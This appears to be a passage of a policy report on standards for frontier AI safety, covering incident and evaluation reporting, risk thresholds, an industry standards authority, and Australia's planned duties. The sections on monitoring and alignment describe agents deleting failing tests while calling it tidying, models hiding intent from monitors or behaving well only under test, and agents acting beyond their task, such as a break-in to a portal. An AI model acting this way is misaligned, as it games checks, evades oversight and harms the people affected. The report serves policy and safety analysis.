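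| Documentation | Ready | Outside checking of accuracy | Formats exist, but developers fill them in unevenly (Ziosi and colleagues) |
| Incident reporting | Ready | Outside checking of what goes unreported | US agencies have published working definitions |
| Reporting of evaluations | Ready | Outside checking without access to the model | Ten institutes agreed on guidance for comparable results (AI Security Institute) |
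| Security of model weights | Ready against criminals and insiders | Safe correction | RAND's levels give an auditor something definite to check |
| Capability thresholds | Format only | Agreement on levels | Companies agree on the main dangers but apply thresholds differently (Frontier Model Forum) |
| Drawing out full abilities | Minimum effort only | Durability | Some models can tell when they are in a test (Casper and Mindermann) |
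| Tests of misuse safeguards | Reporting only | Repeatability | Attackers beat the safeguards of seven companies |
| Safety cases | Format only | Repeatability of the assessor's judgement | A leading developer calls full rigour an aspiration (OpenAI) |
| Monitoring of model reasoning | Not ready | Durability and safe correction | Developers are still working out how to measure its reliability (OpenAI) |
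| Alignment assessment | Not ready | Repeatability and safe correction | A model may hide bad behaviour during a test (Casper and Mindermann) |
| Acceptable risk levels | Not ready | Agreement and repeatability | Companies have no common baseline (Frontier Model Forum) |

### Why incident reporting is ready

Almost everyone who has studied AI incidents wants better reports of them. Ziosi and colleagues found that existing databases use incompatible fields, that voluntary reports under-represent failures by developers, and that few reports lead to any visible response. They class these as implementation problems. A committee could make the fields compatible by agreeing on a form. Including a field for what the developer has done since could make the other two problems easier to fix.

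Definitions are the hard part. The US agencies' practices of October 2026 limit "control incidents" to actions that nobody told the agent to take. Suppose an agent that is meant to analyse sales figures emails a supplier's customers to ask for their data:

- If the agent did this on its own initiative, it is a control incident.
- If a web page contained hidden instructions to send the emails, it is not a control incident, because the definition treats a command from an attacker as an instruction.
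- If the agent tried on its own initiative but a filter blocked the emails, it may be a near-miss.

The developer may not know on the first day which of these happened. A good standard would therefore ask for an early report of what the agent did and let the developer add the cause later. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that a control incident can also be an ordinary cybersecurity incident if the agent breaks into someone else's system, so one form should cover both.

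Before publishing anything, a committee could check repeatability by giving staff at several companies 50 descriptions of real events and counting how often they classified an event the same way. It could then rewrite the definitions that led to disagreement.

A reporting standard should also outlast the models it covers, since it describes events and not the technology behind them. Mistakes in it would do little harm. If the first version left out a question about whether someone had switched off a safeguard, researchers would lack that information until the committee added the question. The main exception is a report that reveals a method of attack, which needs a confidential channel.

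Outsiders can compare an incident report with the developer's logs or victims' accounts, but they can't easily discover an incident that the developer didn't disclose. Legal duties to report would help. A standards committee can write the reporting form, but legislators have to decide who must complete it. On 12 October 2026 the British government announced amendments to a cybersecurity bill that would cover reports of serious AI incidents and near-misses. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* notes that success will depend on which organisations the duty covers and what counts as "frontier".

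### Why reporting of evaluations is ready

A committee can standardise how developers report test results long before it can choose the best test. Suppose two developers each have a model with a 10 percent chance of solving a hacking task on each independent attempt. If the first developer allows one attempt, it will report a success rate of about 10 percent. If the second allows ten attempts and counts the task as solved when any attempt works, it will report about 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the percentages will think the second model is far more dangerous.

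The model's settings, its tools and the scoring rules can distort a comparison in the same way, which is why the institutes' guidance covers both producing and analysing results. A standard report could state all of these, along with the exact version of the model, how hard the testers tried to draw out its abilities, and what the test cannot show. These items don't depend on the type of model, so if the next generation needs a different test, the developer can describe it under the same headings.

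Members of the network have also written about what evaluators should do and disclose. The AI Security Institute summarises a Canadian paper that recommends being as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, while withholding details such as datasets on weapons or successful ways around safeguards. A French paper recommends that evaluators with limited resources first ask which decision a test will inform, and what result would change that decision. If a developer included the answers in every report, readers could see whether the result had any consequences.

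The US government has been more secretive. It asks developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, but doesn't plan to publish details of its framework for assessing their cyber risks, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. There is a reasonable case for hiding individual questions, since a developer could train its model to answer them correctly, but hiding the whole framework prevents others from judging whether the assessment is any good. To address this, a committee could specify a public report and a fuller confidential one.

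Outsiders need access to a model to check whether a developer's report on it is true, although they can check whether the report is complete without it. In Britain, access depends on developers' goodwill because the AI Security Institute cannot legally compel companies to share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September 2026 the institute said that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. A minister announced the following month that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A reporting standard would still be useful without guaranteed access, but readers would have to trust the developer more.

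### Why monitoring of model reasoning is not ready

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. A monitor, often another AI model, can read this text for signs that the first model intends to cheat or go beyond its task. Developers already rely on the technique. OpenAI says it monitors its frontier models in most settings, including every internal use that involves tools.

A standards committee could sensibly require developers to keep records of what their agents do and monitor them for problems. It could not yet specify how much assurance a monitor provides when it finds nothing. For example, an agent asked to repair a program might instead delete the test that the program keeps failing. A monitor will probably detect this if the agent writes that it will delete the test to make the program appear to work, but may miss it if the agent writes only that it is tidying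 up some files. OpenAI calls a model that gives the first explanation more "monitorable". The company measures this property during training and before release, but is still developing better ways to do so.

A fall in alerts can therefore mean that a monitor is missing more sabotage. Suppose an agent sabotages its work in 10 out of 10,000 sessions, and a monitor catches 90 percent of the cases in which the agent states its intention. If the agent states it 9 times out of 10, the monitor will catch about 8 cases. If the next version sabotages its work just as often but states its intention only 3 times out of 10, the monitor will catch about 3. Alerts would fall by more than half, and the developer might report this as an improvement.

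A standard that capped the number of alerts could make this worse. A developer that trained its model until the alerts stopped might teach it to leave out the incriminating sentences while behaving as before. The committee would see fewer alerts, conclude that its standard was working, and miss the mistake. This is an unusually bad failure of the safe correction test. Durability is also doubtful, because a future model might do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

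The same difficulty is more serious when assessing alignment, meaning whether a model's goals and behaviour match what its developer intends. A model that recognises a test may behave well only while it is being tested. Casper and Mindermann add that developers now use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, so the people in charge may also struggle to verify the overseeing AI.

### Why acceptable risk levels are not ready

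Other industries have numerical limits on acceptable risk. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. A similar limit for frontier AI would answer the objection that developers set their own targets. But it would have to pass the agreement and repeatability tests, and it currently fails both.

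First, risk estimates may not be repeatable. Suppose two experts estimate the yearly chance that a model contributes to a biological catastrophe by multiplying three numbers: how many people would attempt an attack, what share of them the model would help past the hardest step, and what share of those would succeed. If each of one expert's numbers is five times the other's, their results differ by a factor of 125, so one might get 1 in 1,000 and the other 1 in 125,000. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, the first expert would ban the model and the second would approve it.

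Companies also disagree about what to compare a model with when judging its risk. The Frontier Model Forum says a developer can use a fixed baseline, such as the level of risk in a particular year, or ask how much its model adds to the risk that already exists. The fixed baseline is clearer, but the Forum worries that it could put a developer at a disadvantage if its competitors take fewer precautions. Measuring only the added risk avoids this problem but lets the total risk grow with each release. If a rule allows each new model to add 10 percent to the existing risk, and each one does, the total will be 2.6 times as high after ten releases and 6.7 times as high after twenty.

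Developers' frameworks also tend to judge each danger separately. The EU code requires developers to examine at least four. If four independent dangers each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in a given year, the chance of at least one occurring that year would be about 1 in 2,500. Ziosi and colleagues found no accepted way to combine such risks, especially when some are much easier to measure than others.

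Even with better measurement, deciding which risks are acceptable, and for what benefits, would remain a political question. Most of the people who would die in a catastrophe have no seat on a standards committee and may gain little from the model. Even the Forum, which represents the developers, says these decisions need public discussion.

### Choosing a method early or leaving it to developers

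In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) warns that pressure to follow standards, even voluntary ones, could be ill-conceived if it comes too early. But he also thinks research alone might take decades to mature. He recommends that companies publish rough commitments, label them as preliminary and keep revising them, as they do with their products. He suggests that critics focus less on how rigorous a commitment is and more on how often the company improves it and whether it resolves the open questions.

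This approach suits a company better than a committee, which may take two years to change a sentence. It also depends on companies wanting to improve. A careless developer can publish a rough commitment and never refine it, or choose whichever test its model is most likely to pass.

A common test gives every developer the same blind spot. Suppose five developers build models with the same dangerous ability, and each developer's own test has an independent 40 percent chance of finding it. A committee then agrees on a better test with a 60 percent chance, but the models are so similar that it finds the ability in all five or in none. The chance that at least one developer finds the ability falls from about 92 percent to 60 percent.

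| Approach | Average share of developers that find the ability | Chance that at least one finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer uses its own test | 40% | 92% |
| All use only the common test | 60% | 60% |
| All use both | 76% | 97% |

The common test is better than five separate ones if developers keep their results to themselves, because more developers will find the danger on average. But if they share results, one discovery is enough to warn everybody, so separate tests are better. Real tests would not be fully independent, so the 92 percent is too optimistic. Even so, the benefit of sharing is a good reason to standardise the reporting of incidents and evaluations before the tests themselves.

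Using both kinds of test gives the best result in either case. A committee could therefore make the common test a minimum that every model must pass, and require each developer to add its own tests and report the results. The advantage would disappear if developers dropped their own tests once they had passed the common one.

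## Proposals that combine consensus standards with other authority

Even a good common test works only if developers are required to use it, and it must be replaced when models become too capable for it. Standards committees cannot enforce a test and are slow to replace one. Several proposals therefore pair consensus standards with a faster organisation, a self-regulator that companies set up together, or a public agency that can compel companies to comply.

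The two sceptical claims require different remedies. If committee members know a better rule but settle for a weaker one, someone outside the committee needs the power to overrule them. Overruling them achieves little if nobody yet knows the better rule, in which case the people setting the rules need a way to learn and revise them quickly.

### General standards and detailed specifications

Roberts and Ziosi weighed three responses to the slowness of the traditional standards bodies. One was to replace them, as happened with internet standards, which ISO tried to write but lost out to newer groups such as the IETF. But the traditional bodies have ties to governments and certification schemes, which can supply some of the outside pressure that safety standards need. Another was to rely more on ISO's faster routes, but Roberts and Ziosi considered these still too slow.

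One proposal would have standards bodies write general requirements for well-established problems, mostly about process and management, while government institutes and industry consortia write detailed specifications for new ones. For example, an ISO standard could require developers to evaluate each model before release, and MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, could supply some of the tests. If a new model made a test useless, MLCommons could replace the test without another ISO ballot.

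ISO and IEC's drafting rules already let a standard cite another document without a date, in which case the latest edition always applies. But the committee must be willing to accept all future changes to that document, which must also be publicly available and widely accepted. A test of whether an AI model will help with biological weapons would probably not qualify, because evaluators keep the questions secret. A regulator would have to name that test instead.

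AI safety institutes are well suited to write such specifications. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* argued in 2024 that few other organisations combine technical staff with a government mandate as they do. But Roberts and Ziosi found that the institutes had only weak links with the ISO/IEC committee on AI. MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, another non-profit group with industry members, had formal liaisons with the committee.

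This division of labour would help most with unsettled science, because an institute can correct a bad test in months. It would help much less with weak agreement, because the committee still has to pass the general text and a developer can ignore both documents unless a law or a customer requires them. Nobody decides between rival specifications either, so if one institute recommends a laboratory study and a consortium offers a cheap multiple-choice test, a developer can choose the cheaper one and say that it met the standard.

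### Zero drafts

In its "zero drafts" pilot, NIST, the US standards agency, collects comments, writes a preliminary document and passes it to a standards body, whose members then negotiate it as usual. Early topics include the documentation of models and data. Roberts and Ziosi say the pilot aims to broaden participation and speed up standards, and they suggest that standards bodies use such drafts more. Some civil society groups told them that outsiders would not have real influence without full participation.

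A zero draft doesn't change who can block the final text. In the earlier example of seven members, the strictest text that can pass under the ISO ballot rule still has a strictness of 3, however strict NIST's draft is. A zero draft could help if the members who would otherwise have written the first draft wanted something looser than 3.

Zero drafts could also help outsiders see how a committee changes a text. If NIST publishes a draft that requires outside testing and the final standard omits that requirement, anyone can see that the committee removed it, but not who asked for the change.

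### The authority that three developers are planning

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body for frontier AI (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*). He wanted the US government to back it, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). It could be a public-private partnership or a self-regulator like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms.

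A working group from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had met several times since July, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed a federal framework but said the leading developers had to set up a standards body even without government support. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September.

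Later that month The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House had considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled after the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

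The companies tentatively call the new body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would have four main tasks:

- supporting outside tests of models before release;
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spelling out how developers should carry out the voluntary safety promises they have already made;
- accrediting independent auditors.

Incident reporting is a sensible place to start, since a committee could standardise it now. The third task could make vague promises easier to check. The working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but some members of the group doubt that it has the resources for increasingly complex tests.

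In the autumn, the founders hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but Stan noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) that nobody had set out its enforcement powers. Hassabis was still making the case for such a body at a summit in Dublin on 14 October. He said that researchers did not fully agree on what the risks were or how large, so the framework would have to adapt quickly (The Irish Times, *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit*, 2026).

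### A small club and the companies outside it

A club of willing companies can agree on stricter rules than a committee open to everyone. In the example of seven members, the three strictest have limits of 6, 8 and 9. If they form their own body and require unanimity, they can agree on 6, twice as strict as the text that passes under the ISO ballot rule. But their standard binds only those three, and the least careful members carry on as before.

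The founders may not all be among the most careful developers either, given Google DeepMind's low governance score in Stelling and colleagues' comparison.

Meta is the most prominent company outside the group. ETV Bharat reports that Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and that Meta wants each company to take responsibility for its own products. Meta's approach has some merit, since a common test can give every developer the same blind spot. But it leaves nobody to notice if one company tests badly. 李 writes that the authority does not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in its first evaluations, although its standards could apply to them later if their models become capable enough. A private body would have no obvious way to enforce those standards against a company that refused to join.

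An agreement that did include Meta was much less demanding. On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Each company is supposed to monitor its models, give an internal team the power to verify safety, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the process. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical newsletter, points out that the 308-word text names no auditors, deadlines or penalties. It also says that the accord was less demanding than what the companies had publicly called for earlier that month, which was true at least of Anthropic and OpenAI. The terms look like the least that every company would accept, but the president also opposed strict rules, so the reluctant companies may not have been the reason the terms were weak.

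In a separate pledge, the Paris call for AI safety and security, six countries and ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, promised to develop and follow common technical standards. Google has not signed it. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, it is unclear how anyone will enforce the pledge.

### What FINRA has that the plan lacks

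FINRA is a private organisation overseen by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The law requires most firms that trade securities for the public to join, so a careless broker can't just stay out. FINRA drafts its own rules and must submit them to the SEC. Most need the SEC's approval before they take effect, and the SEC can also change them on its own initiative. FINRA inspects firms and can fine them, suspend them or ban them from the industry. A firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

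The SEC's oversight of FINRA is a good remedy for weak agreement. If brokers persuaded FINRA to propose a weak rule, the SEC could reject it or write a stricter one. The SEC would then be acting like the regulator in the bargaining example, which is prepared to overrule a weak text even when all seven members support it. The planned AI authority would have been a self-regulator like FINRA, but without a regulator like the SEC above it.

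Government supervision does not guarantee that a self-regulator will catch wrongdoing. FINRA and the SEC both examined Bernard Madoff's firm before his fraud collapsed in 2008, and neither uncovered it. FINRA also deals with offences that people have understood for decades, such as lying to a customer about a risk, whereas the science of testing AI is unsettled. An SEC for AI could overrule a self-regulator's choice of test, but it would face the same scientific uncertainty in choosing a better one.

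Courts have also begun to question how much power a private regulator can exercise alone. In November 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. If Congress gave a private AI regulator the power to shut a developer out of the market, it would probably have to let a public agency review each decision before it took effect.

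### Competition law

The three founders compete with each other, so US antitrust law limits what they can agree on. In 1982 the Supreme Court held ASME, the engineering society behind the boiler code, liable under that law. People with ties to one manufacturer had used their committee positions to issue an interpretation of the code that made a rival's safety device look dangerous.

Six years later the Court considered a fire-safety association's vote on plastic tubing for electrical wires. Makers of steel tubing had recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the plastic tubing, which lost 394 to 390. The Court ruled that this was not protected lobbying.

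Rival companies would face little legal risk in agreeing on how to report incidents, but much more in agreeing to release models more slowly, because they would be restricting what they sell. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an agreement to slow releases in September. As part of his plan, Anthropic also promised to give outside evaluators permanent access like that of its own employees, which requires no agreement between rivals.

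A 2004 law limits the damages a standards body may have to pay, provided the body notifies the government and follows open, balanced procedures with a right of appeal. The law doesn't protect the companies that take part. To qualify for the limit, the AI authority would probably have to give meaningful roles to customers, critics and smaller competitors. Some of them might want looser rules, so the balance that protects competition could make the authority's rules less strict.

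Suspicion of the founders' motives is already widespread. 李 reports that people in the industry worry the authority could become a barrier to new competitors, especially open-source developers. According to AI Central, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has described the developers' safety campaign as an attempt to lock competitors out with compliance costs. Federal supervision would have eased this problem too. Courts have exempted some practices of stock exchanges from antitrust law because the SEC oversees them.

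### Licensed private regulators

Dean Ball, an American policy analyst who has advised the White House on AI, proposed a different kind of public backing in 2025. Under his private governance scheme, a government commission would license private regulators to write standards and certify developers. Participation would be voluntary, but developers that kept their certification would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people caused by misusing their models. A regulator could withdraw this protection from a developer that broke its rules. The government would audit the regulators and could revoke the licence of one that ignored violations, and every developer it had certified would then lose protection.

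Senator Jerry McNerney introduced a similar proposal in California in 2025 as SB 813. Under the bill's original version, the state's attorney general would choose the private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organisations. A developer could then defend itself against a claim for injury or property damage by showing that one of these bodies had certified the model.

Private regulators would compete for customers, and developers might prefer the most lenient. Suppose legal protection is worth $50 million a year to a developer, and a strict regulator and a lenient one both provide it. Meeting the strict regulator's requirements costs $30 million a year and meeting the lenient one's costs $5 million, so the developer saves $25 million a year by choosing the lenient one. If revocation would mean losing one year's protection, the developer still gains from that choice unless the chance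 of revocation is more than 50 percent a year. If it would mean losing three years' protection, the break-even chance falls to about 17 percent. Ball's scheme therefore depends on the government being willing to close down a lenient regulator, even though this would hurt every company relying on it.

The government could easily notice a regulator that never inspected anyone. It would have more trouble comparing two diligent regulators that used different tests, because catastrophes are too rare to show which test was better. The scheme would still be useful while the science is unsettled, since several organisations could try different methods at once. They would learn more if the government made them share their results, which they may be reluctant to do because they compete with each other.

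The legal protection also removes much of the pressure that negligence law puts on developers. If the certificate is based on a weak standard, the public loses a safeguard and gets little in return.

### Australia's mandatory standards

Australia plans to rely on legislation. On 10 November 2026, after the OpenAI agent's break-in to the Medicare statistics portal, the government announced six duties for frontier AI companies that operate in the country. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, they would have to:

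- keep security controls in place during development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- publish and maintain safety frameworks;
- respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes.

The government calls these rules the Australian AI Standards, but they are not consensus standards. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* page says the office will coordinate their design and legislation across government, along with requirements for data centres' energy and water use. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that a new regulator would enforce the safety duties with "significant penalties" and that Australia's AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations. The government expects to introduce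 the legislation in 2027.

A parliamentary committee has since made more detailed but non-binding recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that they include auditing, clear reporting deadlines and evaluators who work inside a developer with "employee-like access". Developers that train their models abroad might meet the same requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. The committee also favours following international standards where appropriate, so ISO documents or the institutes' guidance could still supply some of the details.

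Australia's plan deals with weak agreement directly, because a company cannot vote down a duty or keep its present practice by stalling. Companies can still lobby, and the government has not said which of them count as frontier developers, what counts as a serious risk or how large the penalties will be. A developer could also threaten to withhold its best models from Australia, which is a fairly small market. Australia has some leverage too, because it is offering sites for data centres and OpenAI is involved in building a large one near Sydney.

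Legislation does not resolve the scientific uncertainty about frontier AI risks. Charlton, an Australian minister, has said that frontier AI requires governments to respond to "risks we cannot yet fully evidence", because waiting for undeniable evidence could mean acting too late. The sixth duty would let the rules change as knowledge improves, but whether those changes are improvements depends on the people doing the tests. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where these testers were in the plan and how anyone would know they could do the job.

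Some American states are adding legal duties that private standards could support. Tam reports in *United States* that Illinois will require annual independent audits of compliance from 2028. If the state accepted auditors accredited by the industry authority, the authority's standards could gain some legal force without a federal law.

| Design | Who writes the rules | Who settles disputes | Who checks | What follows a failure | How rules change |
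|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division of labour | Standards bodies, with institutes and consortia for details | The committee; nobody between rival specifications | Auditors, customers or a regulator | Loss of a certificate, unless a law adds more | Authors revise specifications; members vote on standards |
| Planned industry authority | The authority that the developers set up | Undecided | Accredited auditors, perhaps the authority | Not set out | Undecided |
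| FINRA | FINRA, subject to the SEC | The SEC, then the courts | FINRA's examiners | Fine, suspension or ban | FINRA proposes; the SEC approves or imposes |
| Ball's private governance | Licensed private regulators | The private regulator, under government audit | The private regulator | Loss of protection from lawsuits | Each private regulator revises its own |
| Australia's plan | Government and parliament | The regulator; role of the courts not yet set out | The AI Safety Institute | "Significant penalties" | Updated standards and rules |

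### "Adopt or strengthen" for incident reports

Australia could also borrow from the American law on cribs, which requires the regulator to adopt the industry's standard or issue a stricter one. Incident reporting would suit this approach, since the government has not yet said how quickly companies must notify it of incidents.

Suppose a standards committee writes a reporting standard, and the longest-running argument is about the deadline. The members settle on 30 days. The regulator then goes through the text item by item:

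| Item | Committee's text | Regulator's decision |
|---|---|---|
| What to report | Significant actions that nobody told an agent to take and that broke its operator's controls | Adopt |
| Form | What the agent did and which systems it reached; the cause can follow later | Adopt |
| Recipient | Any public contact address of the affected organisation | Strengthen: also a government duty officer, day or night |
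| First notice | Within 30 days | Strengthen: within 72 hours |
| Start of the deadline | When the developer discovers the incident | Strengthen: when it discovers the incident or should have, with proper monitoring |

The change of recipient responds to an incident reported in The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026), in which OpenAI's message about the Medicare portal went to a generic inbox that officials checked only once a day. Changing when the deadline starts removes an incentive for carelessness, because a developer could otherwise avoid reporting indefinitely by never looking at its logs.

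The regulator could justify the shorter deadline without any record of injuries. If an agent gets into a system through a security hole, someone else may find the same hole before the system's owner closes it. If the chance of this is 1 percent a day, it would be 57 percent over the 84 days that OpenAI took to notify Australia, 26 percent over 30 days, and 3 percent over three days. The shorter deadline would add little work for the developer because the first notice does not have to explain the cause. European data protection law already gives companies 72 hours to report many breaches of personal data.

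A committee member that expects the regulator to require a 72-hour deadline anyway has more to gain from helping design a form its engineers can complete quickly than from holding out for 30 days.

However, penalties could discourage honest reports. A developer that expects a fine may classify a break-in as an ordinary software fault. The Australian parliamentary committee recommends that regulators be barred from using the information in certain compulsory reports to impose penalties, although they could still investigate independently. This would encourage early reports, but a company might also report an incident quickly to make a later case against it harder.

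"Adopt or strengthen" works here because three days is clearly stricter than 30, and there is a clear reason to think it safer. For a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, a stricter threshold may not improve safety. Suppose the committee requires developers to add safeguards if a model scores above 60 percent on a multiple-choice test. The regulator could lower the threshold to 40 percent, but if the questions measure the wrong skills, a dangerous model might score 30 and its developer would not have to add safeguards. The rule might also be harder to correct once it was law.

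For such a test, the regulator could adopt the committee's reporting format, require several kinds of test and give each requirement an expiry date. It might also need the power to halt a release while experts disputed the results. Tam reports that several bills in Congress would create ways to suspend dangerous systems, but none had become law by late November 2026. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California's proposals that month included emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies.

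A law that creates such a power also has to assign the burden of proof. Aircraft manufacturers have to satisfy the regulator before they can sell an airliner, whereas the US consumer product regulator generally has to justify a rule while the product stays on sale. If neither the developer nor the regulator can prove its case about a new model, the model stays off the market under the first approach but can be released under the second.
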